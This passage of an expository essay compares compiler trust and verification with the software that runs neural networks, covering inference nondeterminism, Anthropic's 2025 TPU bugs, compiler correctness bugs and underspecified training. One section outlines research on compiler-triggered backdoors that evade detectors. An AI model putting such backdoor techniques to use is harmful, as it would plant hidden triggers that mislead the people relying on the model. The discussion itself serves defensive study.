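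Wheeler's 2009 dissertation includes a formal proof that the method works under stated assumptions. Wheeler also tested it on four compilers: a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and GCC, which is large and widely used.

The second compiler can be unsuitable for everyday work because it is slow or produces code for another kind of processor. It can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the comparison. An ordinary mistake in it would most likely make the files differ, causing a false alarm rather than hiding a corrupted compiler. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose or write the second one after the attack.

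A match proves only that the source accurately represents the executable. A compiler whose source confuses "less than or equal to" with "less than" would pass. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015. In 2016, programmers discovered that one update quietly added calls for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled, and Wheeler says the method wouldn't normally detect this kind of thing. After a match, people still have to read the source, but they know it represents the executable.

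### Starting from 357 bytes

Another response is to stop relying on inherited executables. A bootstrappable build begins with a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte. That program builds a slightly more capable one from source, which builds the next, and so on up to a full modern compiler. According to a comment in *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler*, an online discussion, Guix, a system for building and installing software, starts from a single 357-byte seed plus libguile. The comment links to a 2023 Guix announcement. Another participant had mapped the steps of stage0, one such chain, and gave a talk about it in 2025.

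The figure of 357 bytes understates what users have to trust. They also have to trust libguile, the library behind the language of Guix's build instructions, which is far larger than the seed. The trusted base for the claim that each executable really comes from its published source also includes the operating system and processor that run the build, and the source code of every compiler in the chain, because any compiler could insert something into the next. The advantage is that people can read this source code, whereas they had no practical way to read the executables it replaces. Zig's developers chose instead to rely on an executable, their ready-made WebAssembly copy of the compiler.

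These methods make it possible to check executables, but according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, "approximately no one" checks that the executables they receive match the source, even for open systems such as Linux.

Neither method covers the processor. Wheeler notes that comparing a chip with its design is much harder than comparing two files, and that chip makers often have no legal right to know everything that should be on the chip. In 2016, University of Michigan researchers demonstrated a sabotaged processor called A2. A single employee at a chip factory could plant the sabotage by adding as little as one gate, a basic circuit element.

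### Executing and checking

Wheeler's comparison is a checking layer. It has a specification, that the executable must match the source, and it can reject an executable that doesn't. It therefore catches a corrupted compiler that an executing layer, such as an interpreter, would run even if the interpreter were perfect.

A sound executing layer is necessary for a system to give correct results reliably, but it is never sufficient. A checking layer can be sufficient for the property it checks. Lampson and colleagues built a system on this principle. Before a server grants a request, the system has to establish who is asking and what they may do, which can involve searching databases and contacting distant machines. Untrusted software can do all of this, because a very simple algorithm then checks whether the evidence justifies granting the request. The trusted base contains only this algorithm,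 the encryption that protects the evidence, and the keys. This small base is sufficient to keep intruders out even if an untrusted part breaks down, although the system may then refuse legitimate users. Lampson and colleagues call such a system "fail-secure".

The same holds for the neural network that sorts lists. If the property is that every list the user receives is correctly sorted, the trusted base is the checker, its specification and whatever runs the checker. A checking layer therefore needs its own executing layer, but that layer only has to run a few lines of code correctly. The network's weights are outside the base, and so is the runtime that multiplies them, as long as it is separate from the checker.

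Anderson's conditions apply here too. If the system skips the check when it is busy, an unsorted list can reach the user. The checker must also protect its own copy of the input. If the network's software could replace a stored input of 3, 1, 2 with 5, 5, 5, the checker would accept 5, 5, 5 as a correct answer. If the checker grew to the size of GCOS III, nobody could be sure that it rejects every bad list.

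In attestation, a computer certifies which program produced a result, and the client who receives the result can verify the certificate. Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026) note in *Cerisier* that the trusted base for attestation typically contains only hardware and firmware, not the operating system or applications. In their example, a client asks an untrusted machine for a calculation whose answer should be 42. The certificate establishes that a program identified by a fingerprint of its code produced the answer. It doesn't establish that the program is correct, so Rousseau and colleagues separately prove that this program certifies only 42. A certificate could identify a language model's weights in the same way, but the client would still need a separate reason to believe the model's answer.

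## The software that runs a learned model on its hardware

A company that moves a trained network to a new kind of processor keeps the weights and changes the runtime, just as each programmer who moved Richards's compiler to a new machine kept the compiler and wrote a new INTCODE interpreter. In this most literal comparison, the network is the portable program and the runtime is the machine-dependent layer.

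### Weights as a portable program

A trained network usually arrives as a file of weights and a graph, which lists the operations and the results each one needs. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to run the network. A runtime can interpret the graph, calling a ready-made routine for each operation, or a compiler can translate the whole network into machine code in advance. The parts correspond to those of a BCPL system as follows.

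| BCPL | Learned model |
|---|---|
| Compiler in the form of OCODE or INTCODE | Weights and graph |
| OCODE | Graph language, such as StableHLO |
| PLUS, DIV and other statements | Matrix multiplication and other operations |
| INTCODE interpreter | Runtime that calls a routine for each operation |
| Code generator | Compiler for neural networks |
| Library for input and output | Code that groups requests and picks each next token |

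*OpenXLA Benchmark* describes StableHLO as a portability layer, with hardware-specific code generation below it.

Moving a network can resemble moving BCPL, too. *From CUDA and JAX to TorchTPU* (Lukyanenko, 2026) describes moving a puzzle-solving network from a GPU (a processor that does many calculations at once) to TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Getting it to run was easy, but the first version of the search took 5.7 times as long as an earlier TPU version written with different software. After Lukyanenko rewrote several parts and fixed a subtle bug, the search ran 25 percent faster per step than the earlier one, and its solutions to six test puzzles had the same total length.

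### How large the runtime is

A runtime can be short if speed doesn't matter. Karpathy's llama2.c runs language models of the Llama 2 family in fewer than 1,000 lines of C, which a C programmer could read in a day. It multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers in a plain loop, adding one product at a time.

Companies that serve large models to many users need far more code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes the three parts of torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler. The first extracts a graph from the programmer's Python code, and the second optimises the graph and turns it into lower-level code. The third is a set of separate compilers that produce machine code, with GCC or Clang used for ordinary processors and Triton for GPUs. Clang is built on LLVM, whose back ends alone have about a million lines, roughly a thousand times as many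 as llama2.c.

AMD's GPU compiler also uses LLVM (Lebar, 2026, *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*). On NVIDIA's GPUs, a compiler called ptxas does the last translation. NVIDIA does not publish the source code for ptxas, so outsiders can test it but can't audit it the way a programmer can audit an INTCODE interpreter.

Part of the difference in size comes from the number of operations. OCODE has fewer than 60 kinds of statement, while PyTorch has thousands of operators, according to Lattner's *What about TVM, XLA, and AI compilers?* (2025). Lattner argues that engineers once wrote fast GPU routines by hand for the important operations, but that this stopped working as the number of operators grew.

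The layer also changes quickly. In *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them*, the cloud company Together AI describes using AI agents to rewrite and combine the GPU routines that run a model. It reports 2,118 tokens per second for one small Llama model, compared with 1,649 for its own hand-written version. If agents write new routines for each model, auditors can't rely on their checks of the old ones.

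### An interface that leaves the order of additions open

INTCODE left one thing undefined that mattered in practice, the rounding of negative quotients. A graph doesn't specify the order in which to add numbers, which matters in almost every operation. Matrix multiplication requires sums of thousands of products. The order would make no difference for whole numbers, but neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every step, so the order can change the result.

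Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and −998. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 998 leaves 2. If it starts from the right, 4 − 998 is −994, and 1,000 − 994 is 6, the exact answer. Both calculations round correctly at every step. If the sum is one token's score and another token has a score of 5, the order of addition determines which token scores higher.

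BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, stores the equivalent of between two and three decimal digits, although hardware usually keeps more while adding. More digits reduce the rounding error, but the sum can still depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes a test with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders, with Python's usual 64-bit numbers, gave 102 different sums.

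Runtimes vary the order of additions because they divide long sums among many parallel units. The best division depends on the kind of GPU and on how many requests the server handles together. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that servers group requests into batches to save time, so the same request can share a batch with different requests each time. The batch size affects how the GPU routines split their sums, and the resulting small rounding differences carry through the layers into the choice of tokens.

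Two correct runtimes can therefore produce different outputs for the same input. Zig's developers could compare two copies of their compiler byte by byte and treat any difference as a fault, but engineers who move a network to new hardware usually can't apply that test to its outputs.

### How often the text changes

Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the model always took the most probable token, without random sampling. The company still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

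Thinking Machines traced such differences to batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. Many people blame parallel units that finish in an unpredictable order, but when the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical. When it used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 of a model's answers matched.

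Different hardware has a larger effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three language models on four sets of problems, using three types of NVIDIA GPU. With 16-bit arithmetic and zero temperature, a model's output differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31 to 100 percent of the problems in each set. They also traced some apparent hardware variation to one model's prompt template, which inserts the current date, so runs on either side of midnight received different prompts.

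The scores can change along with the text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, varied by up to 9 percent, or about three problems. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

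Small rounding errors matter because language models often come close to a tie. Cooper and colleagues found that at about one position in 100, the two most probable tokens have probabilities within roughly 10 percent of each other. With 16-bit arithmetic, a change of GPU typically shifts the ratio between them by about 6 percent. Suppose the shift exceeds the gap at six positions in 1,000, and half of those shifts go in the direction that changes the winner. The chance of a change is then 0.003 per token, and for an answer of 500 tokens it is

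1 − (1 − 0.003)^500 ≈ 0.78.

After one token changes, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can change completely. Reducing the errors to a tenth of their size would reduce the number of token changes to about a tenth, but not to zero.

Most of these differences are harmless to someone asking a model for a biography of Feynman. They cause more trouble in reinforcement learning, where one runtime often generates a model's answers and another computes how to adjust the weights. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, a small mismatch between the two made training collapse partway through unless the company added a mathematical correction. When both runtimes used identical arithmetic, training went smoothly without the correction.

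### Three faults at Anthropic

Normal variation also makes real faults harder to recognise. Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It aims for the same quality of response on all three, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributed the complaints to three overlapping faults.

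One bug, unrelated to hardware-specific software, sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers, that rose to 16 percent in the worst hour.

The other two were in the TPU software. Anthropic misconfigured some TPU servers, and an optimisation there occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer. This affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

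The remaining fault was in XLA, the compiler that translates networks into TPU instructions, and it affected the choice of the next token. Before Claude draws a token at random, it narrows the options to the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.095 and 0.005 and the threshold is 0.99, the first three stay. If the software drops the first token by mistake, the most likely token can't be selected, and the second appears about 75 percent of the time instead of 30 percent.

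Anthropic had already seen a milder version of this problem in December 2024, when its engineers found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but XLA converted some operations to 32 bits because TPUs run them faster that way, so operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could disagree.

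In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code to remove this mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly by tolerating mistakes among the least probable ones. For some batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Haiku 3.5. McAllister thought it had probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, although the engineers couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

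The symptoms depended on which operations ran before and after the faulty one, and even on whether debugging tools were enabled, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The faulty operation gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the other two faults produced different symptoms at the same time.

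Anthropic switched to an exact version of the operation and accepted a small loss of speed. The operation always had a simple specification: the tokens it returns must include the most probable one. A short test could have checked its results against a plain search at many batch sizes. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests" (tests of individual pieces of code).

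A perfect runtime would not prevent every such decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a later round of complaints to three product changes. One altered the default amount of reasoning, one dropped earlier reasoning from a cache, and one changed the standing instructions to make answers shorter. All three affected the model's inputs and settings, so the runtime could have executed the network faithfully throughout, satisfying I(P, x) = P(x).

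### Compilers that change the network

Compilers for neural networks often produce wrong results without warning. Li and colleagues found that of 296 high-priority problems PyTorch's developers recorded in a year, 138 concerned torch.compile, and 57 of those involved silently wrong output. One such bug stopped the language model OLMo from learning properly.

Li and colleagues also examined 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. The most common type, about a fifth of the total, involved operations that overwrite data in place. The compiler could fail to track that two names referred to the same data, so a change made under one name produced a wrong value under the other. Five leading testing tools together detected only 33.8 percent of the bugs in a benchmark. Li and colleagues then built a tool around the patterns they had seen and found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

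A compiler can also change a network without containing a bug in the usual sense. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) distinguish three standards for a compiled network that sorts inputs into categories. The strictest requires identical scores for every input, the next requires only the same final category for every input, and the loosest requires the same category only for the inputs tested. In their tests of three compilers, the scores always changed slightly, usually by less than one part in a million, but the categories matched on all 100 sampled inputs. The compilers therefore met only the loosest standard.

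An attacker can exploit the fact that tests cover only some inputs. Chen and colleagues made networks that behaved normally before compilation but had a backdoor afterwards, so a hidden trigger in the input controlled the result. The attack worked on six models, with three unmodified commercial compilers and two hardware platforms. On ordinary inputs, the compiled networks made the same predictions as the originals. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the networks before compilation.

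Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers that nobody had planted in 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In 31 of them, they found triggers that changed a prediction after compilation. They were searching for unusual inputs, so this doesn't mean that ordinary users often get wrong results.

In the earlier attack by Clifford and colleagues, a malicious compiler adds the backdoor, much as Thompson's compiler added one to the login program. An honest compiler would defeat that attack but not the one that Chen and colleagues describe. Anyone who tests a network for backdoors, including any that an attacker placed in the weights during training, therefore also has to test the compiled version that will run.

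### Checking a runtime against the network's definition

The network's mathematical definition is the runtime's specification, because it determines what each output should be. But the definition uses real numbers with unlimited digits, so no runtime can match it exactly. Engineers can either allow some rounding error or have the definition specify the number format and the order of every addition.

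Proofs about real numbers are still useful for checking a compiler's rewrites. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a compiler replaces

((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1 with 0.1 × x + 0.2.

A line of algebra proves that the original and shorter formulas are equal for every real number x. A computer-checked proof of this kind would rule out a compiler that wrote 0.4 instead of 0.2, but it would not rule out rounding differences. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, with x = 1, the original formula gives 0.30000000000000004. The compiler computes 0.3 − 0.1 in advance and gets 0.19999999999999998, and the shorter formula then gives 0.3. Guaranteeing that such differences never change a category or a token would also require a proof that the error is smaller than the gap between the top two scores. When those scores are nearly tied, the error is often not smaller than the gap.

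Comparison tests need less work than proofs. Lebar had AI models write a program that generates random GPU programs, compiles them with ptxas and checks whether the compiled versions still do the same thing. After about ten days it had found some 80 programs that ptxas translated wrongly, though several probably shared a cause. Lebar also spent more than $10,000 in a few hours on AI agents that read LLVM's source code. They reported hundreds of possible bugs, most of which nobody had checked when Lebar wrote. In one that Lebar examined, LLVM splits a single write to memory into two, so another part of the program could occasionally read a half-finished value, a kind of fault that random testing tends to miss.

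When training runs use different hardware, engineers can only compare the results statistically. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) used TPUs to train a new copy of a language model that its developers had trained on GPUs. They judged the match by the new model's performance on data kept out of training. This comparison is good evidence that the TPU software generally works, but it could miss a fault that affects only rare inputs.

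Fixing the order of additions allows a much stricter test. Cooper and colleagues wrote routines for the matrix multiplications in a language model that add in the same order on every GPU and at every small batch size. In seven test cases, all three types of GPU produced identical bits. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and problem set, models using these routines also wrote identical text on all three types for every problem. The other combination differed on a single problem, where two tokens tied exactly on one GPU because of an operation that the routines don't cover.

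Cooper and colleagues say that agreement now depends only on each GPU following the published standard for 32-bit arithmetic. This is true of the algorithm, but compilers such as ptxas still translate the routines before they run, so those compilers also belong in the trusted computing base.

Exactness makes the runtime slower. The new routines can't use tensor cores, the fastest matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs, because NVIDIA doesn't document how they round and the rounding differs between generations. The routines are still 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues, which did the arithmetic in 32 bits but didn't fix the order of operations. The routines from Thinking Machines use tensor cores but guarantee identical results only on one kind of GPU. With them, a test of 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

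Once a runtime reproduces its results exactly, an auditor can replay a request and compare the bits. Cooper and colleagues describe two systems that use replay. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, checks it at intervals against a slower calculation with a fixed order, and goes back if the two disagree. It works only between GPUs of the same kind. Hawkeye simulates NVIDIA's tensor cores on a CPU, so an auditor doesn't need the same GPU, but it is about ten times slower.

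An auditor can replay a random sample of requests instead of all of them. In its first weeks, the routing error at Anthropic affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, so a sample of 500 would have had a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.992^500) of including at least one affected request. To replay the sample, the auditor would also need a record of the random numbers that the server used to pick tokens. Sampling finds a common fault with few replays, but it gives little assurance about any one answer.

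For matrix multiplication, a checker can avoid replay with a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. Suppose a layer has inputs 1 and 2, one unit with weights 5 and 6, and another with weights 7 and 8. The correct sums are 5 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 17 and 7 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 23. The checker adds the units' corresponding weights in advance, getting 5 + 7 = 12 and 6 + 8 = 14. When the server returns its results, the checker calculates 12 × 1 + 14 × 2 = 40 and compares this with the total of those results, which should be 17 + 23 = 40. If the server returned 17 and 24, the total of 41 would reveal the error.

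Two errors could cancel out, for example if the server returned 18 and 22. The checker therefore adds up a random selection of units, keeps the selection secret from the server, and repeats the test with other selections. Each selection has at least an even chance of exposing a wrong result, so 20 of them would all miss it less than one time in a million. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units, repeating the calculation takes about 16.8 million multiplications, while the 20 tests take about 82,000.

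The method is exact for whole numbers. With floating-point numbers, even a correct result can fail to match exactly, so the checker has to allow a small tolerance. A dishonest server could then introduce errors small enough to pass, and these might change which token the model outputs when the top candidates are nearly tied.

A server can supply a cryptographic proof of inference, which shows that its output came from particular weights. A client can check the proof without seeing the weights, which a company may want to keep secret. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the network. These systems also usually convert the network to whole-number arithmetic, so the proof applies to the converted network, whose answers may occasionally differ from the original's.

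None of these methods tests whether an answer is true. If the model's weights had made "Boston" the most probable birthplace for Feynman, Thinking Machines' exact routines would have produced "Boston" 1,000 times.

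## What a compiler has and a learned model lacks: a specification

We need a standard outside the network's weights to call "Boston" the wrong birthplace for Feynman. For compiled programs, the standard is the source code, and one group has used it to prove most of a realistic compiler correct.

### What it means to preserve a program's meaning

*Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into instructions for the PowerPC, a processor popular in aircraft. Leroy's group wrote most of CompCert in the proof assistant Coq, which helps people construct formal proofs and checks every step.

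The central theorem compares the behaviour of two programs, the source S and the translation T. A program's behaviour consists of what it reads and writes as it runs, and whether it ends normally, ends with an error or runs forever. Requiring S and T to have exactly the same possible behaviours would be too strict, because C leaves some decisions to the compiler. In the expression f() + g(), for example, either function may run first. If f prints "a" and g prints "b", the source allows both "ab" and "ba", but the translation will usually print only one of them. Leroy therefore requires that if S is safe, every behaviour of T is also a behaviour of S:

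S safe ⇒ (for every B, T ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B),

where T ⇓ B means that T can run with behaviour B. S is safe if none of its possible runs does anything undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. The translation may print "ab" or "ba", but never "aa". If the source could divide by zero, the theorem guarantees nothing.

The theorem doesn't cover running time or memory use, so it wouldn't rule out the timing leak that Lau and colleagues studied. The theorem also allows the compiler to reject a program. For instance, CompCert rejects any function with more than 4 gigabytes of local variables. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless.

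Leroy treats a specification as a set of acceptable behaviours. If every behaviour of S is in that set, it follows that every behaviour of T is too. Leroy's group proved this once for all specifications, so the proof does not depend on what a program is for. A correct translation also preserves mistakes in the source, such as the one in the rounding function.

### What the proof covers and what testing found

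In 2009 the CompCert compiler translated a program in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Each pass had a proof that every step of the original program corresponds to steps of the new one with the same visible effects. These proofs combine into one for the whole chain. The Coq code has 42,000 lines and took about three person-years. Of that code, 14 percent is the compiler, 10 percent defines the languages and 76 percent is proof. In a small set of tests, the compiled programs were on average 12 percent slower than those from GCC with its usual optimisations.

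Leroy lists what users still have to trust:

- the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions
- the parts without a proof, which include the parser (the part that reads the program text) and the assembler
- the software that turns the Coq code into an executable
- Coq itself

CompCert's *Context and motivations* puts the proved share at about 90 percent of the compiler's algorithms.

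Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested this division between proved and unproved parts. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

Testing found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's unproved front end. In one, CompCert's code returned false for −1 <= (1 && x), which is always true because the right-hand side is 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from the formal definition of the PowerPC. The definition omitted one instruction's 16-bit limit on offsets, so CompCert produced an offset that didn't fit. The assembler rejected it, so no wrong program resulted. Testing found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation passes, though it found bugs in the optimisation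 passes of every other compiler tested. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert's development version had turned up no wrong code.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, found the same pattern in later bug records. None of the problems were in the proved parts, and most were in the last step, which expands and prints the instructions for a particular processor. In one version, this step printed the instruction "nand" as "and". Like Richards's interpreter, the step is small and each processor needs its own version. Its small size did not make it reliable, because nobody had proved it correct or tested every case.

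Csmith depends on the source code having a definite meaning. The C standard of the time had 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, and Csmith avoids programs whose results depend on any of them. Each test program therefore has one correct result, and if it gives different results under two compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong.

### Looking for the source of a trained network

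If one could prove a similar theorem about training, with the weights in place of the translated program, it would be much stronger than anything a runtime can guarantee. The main objection is that such a theorem has nothing to refer to:

1. A theorem of semantic preservation judges a compiler's output against its source.
2. A trained network has no source that fixes its correct behaviour on new inputs.
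3. Therefore nobody can state such a theorem for a trained network.

If this is right, better proof tools won't help, because there is no specification to prove the model against. But people write or collect several things before training a network, and any of them might serve as the equivalent of a compiler's source program.

The training data is the obvious candidate for a specification. Suppose a shop wants a model to predict delivery charges, and its records cover orders of one, two and three items. Model A predicts a charge of n pounds for n items, and Model B predicts n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) pounds.

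| Items | Recorded charge | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £1 | £1 |
| 2 | £2 | £2 | £2 |
| 3 | £3 | £3 | £3 |
| 4 | none | £4 | £10 |

The records determine the charge only for orders like those already made. Testing the models on records set aside wouldn't distinguish them, because those orders also have at most three items. The records give no reason to prefer Model A, though most people would because it is simpler. If the shop delivers large orders free, both models are wrong.

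The loss function specifies how to weigh errors against each other. If three customers paid £3, £3 and £9 for identical orders, squared error favours a prediction of £5, the average, while absolute error favours £3. Both losses are zero for Models A and B on the original records, so neither determines the charge for four items. A language model's loss doesn't depend on whether the text the model predicts is true.

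If the data, the starting weights, the order of the examples and the arithmetic are fixed, the training program determines every weight and therefore the model's answer to every possible input. One can then state a theorem that this program computes these weights from these data, and an auditor could check it by repeating the training on a runtime that reproduces the arithmetic exactly. But by this standard, whatever charge the model gives for four items is correct by definition. Leroy's group defined the meaning of C separately from the compiler. Had they defined it as whatever CompCert does with a program, the proof would have been trivial, and the six bugs in the front end would have counted as correct behaviour.

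A written description of good behaviour is independent of the weights and applies to inputs that nobody foresaw. A current example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the spec around five values, including honesty and care, arguing that capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The spec settles clear cases, such as a model that deliberately deceives the person it is helping, but leaves open many cases in which two values conflict.

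A specification written in ordinary language can sometimes be made formal. The C standard is also in English, and Leroy's group turned the subset they needed into about 1,100 lines of formal definitions. They could do this because C programs combine a limited number of constructs, most of which the standard describes fairly precisely. A formal definition of "care", however, would have to cover anything a user might ask. Even for C, formalization has limits. Leroy found it hard to define what a correct parser would preserve, because a program's text has no formal meaning until something has parsed it.

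The remaining candidate is a formal specification of the outputs, such as the two conditions for sorting. For any input, it determines whether an output is acceptable. The shop's official price list would be such a specification, but a shop with a complete price list does not need to train a model. Formal specifications are useful for learned systems mainly when checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

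The second premise therefore holds for most tasks that people train networks to do. The training program determines how a network behaves but not which outputs are correct, and a formal specification of correct outputs is often unavailable. The conclusion is slightly too strong, because one can state a theorem about the training program, though it wouldn't give anyone a reason to trust the network's answers.

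### Training as compilation

Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017), by contrast, argues that a neural network's source code is the data set, which defines the desired behaviour, together with the network's design, which provides a rough skeleton. Training compiles them into the weights. When a network fails on rare cases, its developers add examples and train it again, just as a C programmer edits the source rather than the machine code. Karpathy also expected correctness to be easier to guarantee for networks, because a typical one consists mostly of two operations, matrix multiplication and replacing negative numbers with zero. That advantage applies to the layer that executes the network, and it is smaller now that PyTorch has thousands of operators.

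This view is stronger than the shop example suggests, because a source doesn't have to determine a single result. Leroy's theorem lets the compiler choose between "ab" and "ba", and one could treat the random starting weights as a similar free choice. Training would then be correct if it returned any network that the source allows, meaning any that the training procedure could return with a low loss and a good score on held-out data (examples of the same kind that developers keep out of training). The network's design can also exclude many unwanted models. If the shop allowed only straight-line formulas, Model B would be impossible. A good held-out score is also evidence about average accuracy on new inputs of the same kind.

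How useful this is depends on how much the allowed networks differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary test photos averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos gave little or no indication of how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

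D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in systems closer to practical use. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic with such a camera could get better or worse results depending on those starting weights.

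In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to score how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human scores about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. Each version then scored sentences such as "a doctor is walking" against the same sentence about a man or a woman. The correlation between these scores and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others. Nothing in the training data or the loss required either result.

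The C standard describes what is undefined, so a programmer can try to avoid it, but no comparable list exists of the inputs that are too unlike a network's training data. This weakens a possible defence of Karpathy's view, that unfamiliar cameras and pixelated photos are like undefined behaviour in C, where a compiler's theorem guarantees nothing either. The networks that the training procedure allows also differ on familiar inputs. On average, two copies of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifier disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary test photos, although their overall accuracy was almost the same. The training procedure allows both answers, so a person has to look at the photo to decide between them, whereas if two compilers disagree about one of Csmith's programs, the source is enough to establish that at least one is wrong.

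Some failures of trained networks have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues also discuss a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so every well-trained copy would tend to use them. In Karpathy's terms, this is a mistake in the source, like the rounding function that returns −2, whereas an underspecified source leaves the behavior open.

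Later studies of language models had mixed results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes, and identified some as outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token predictions differ between models trained with different seeds. The differences grew early in training, then shrank among the larger models but not the smaller ones. Predictions were more similar for common words than for rare ones.

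*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found more stability. It tested whether three models with different seeds preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, in 3,264 combinations of grammar topic and training setup. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst seeds differed by at most 0.02 in half of the combinations and by at most 0.16 in nine out of ten. Training data probably determine common grammar patterns quite well, since nearly every sentence gives evidence about them. In medical imaging, where data are scarcer, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) still treats variation between seeds as a reason to require stronger evidence before calling one model better than another.

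Even if larger models agreed completely, this would show only that the data and the network's design determine an answer. The models could all make the same mistake, as the cancer classifiers would if they all relied on ink marks.

### Networks compiled from written programs

Some networks do have a source program, because they are compiled from one instead of being trained. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes RASP, a small programming language for the kinds of calculation that can be done by transformers, the networks behind most language models. The Tracr compiler turns RASP programs into transformer weights. If a RASP program counts how often each letter occurs in its input, the compiled network must output 2, 1, 2 for the letters a, b, a. Any other output is a compiler bug, as it would be in CompCert.

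Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, proved a theorem of this kind for a small language called Cajal. Its programs work with true and false, and it compiles them into simple units that only multiply by weights and add. Using one number for each truth value doesn't work. If true is 2 and false is 5, a program that always returns true needs a single weight that turns both 2 and 5 into 2, and no such weight exists. Cajal therefore uses two numbers, with true as (1, 0) and false as (0, 1). The program "if x then false else true" becomes two units:

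first output = 0 × first input + 1 × second input
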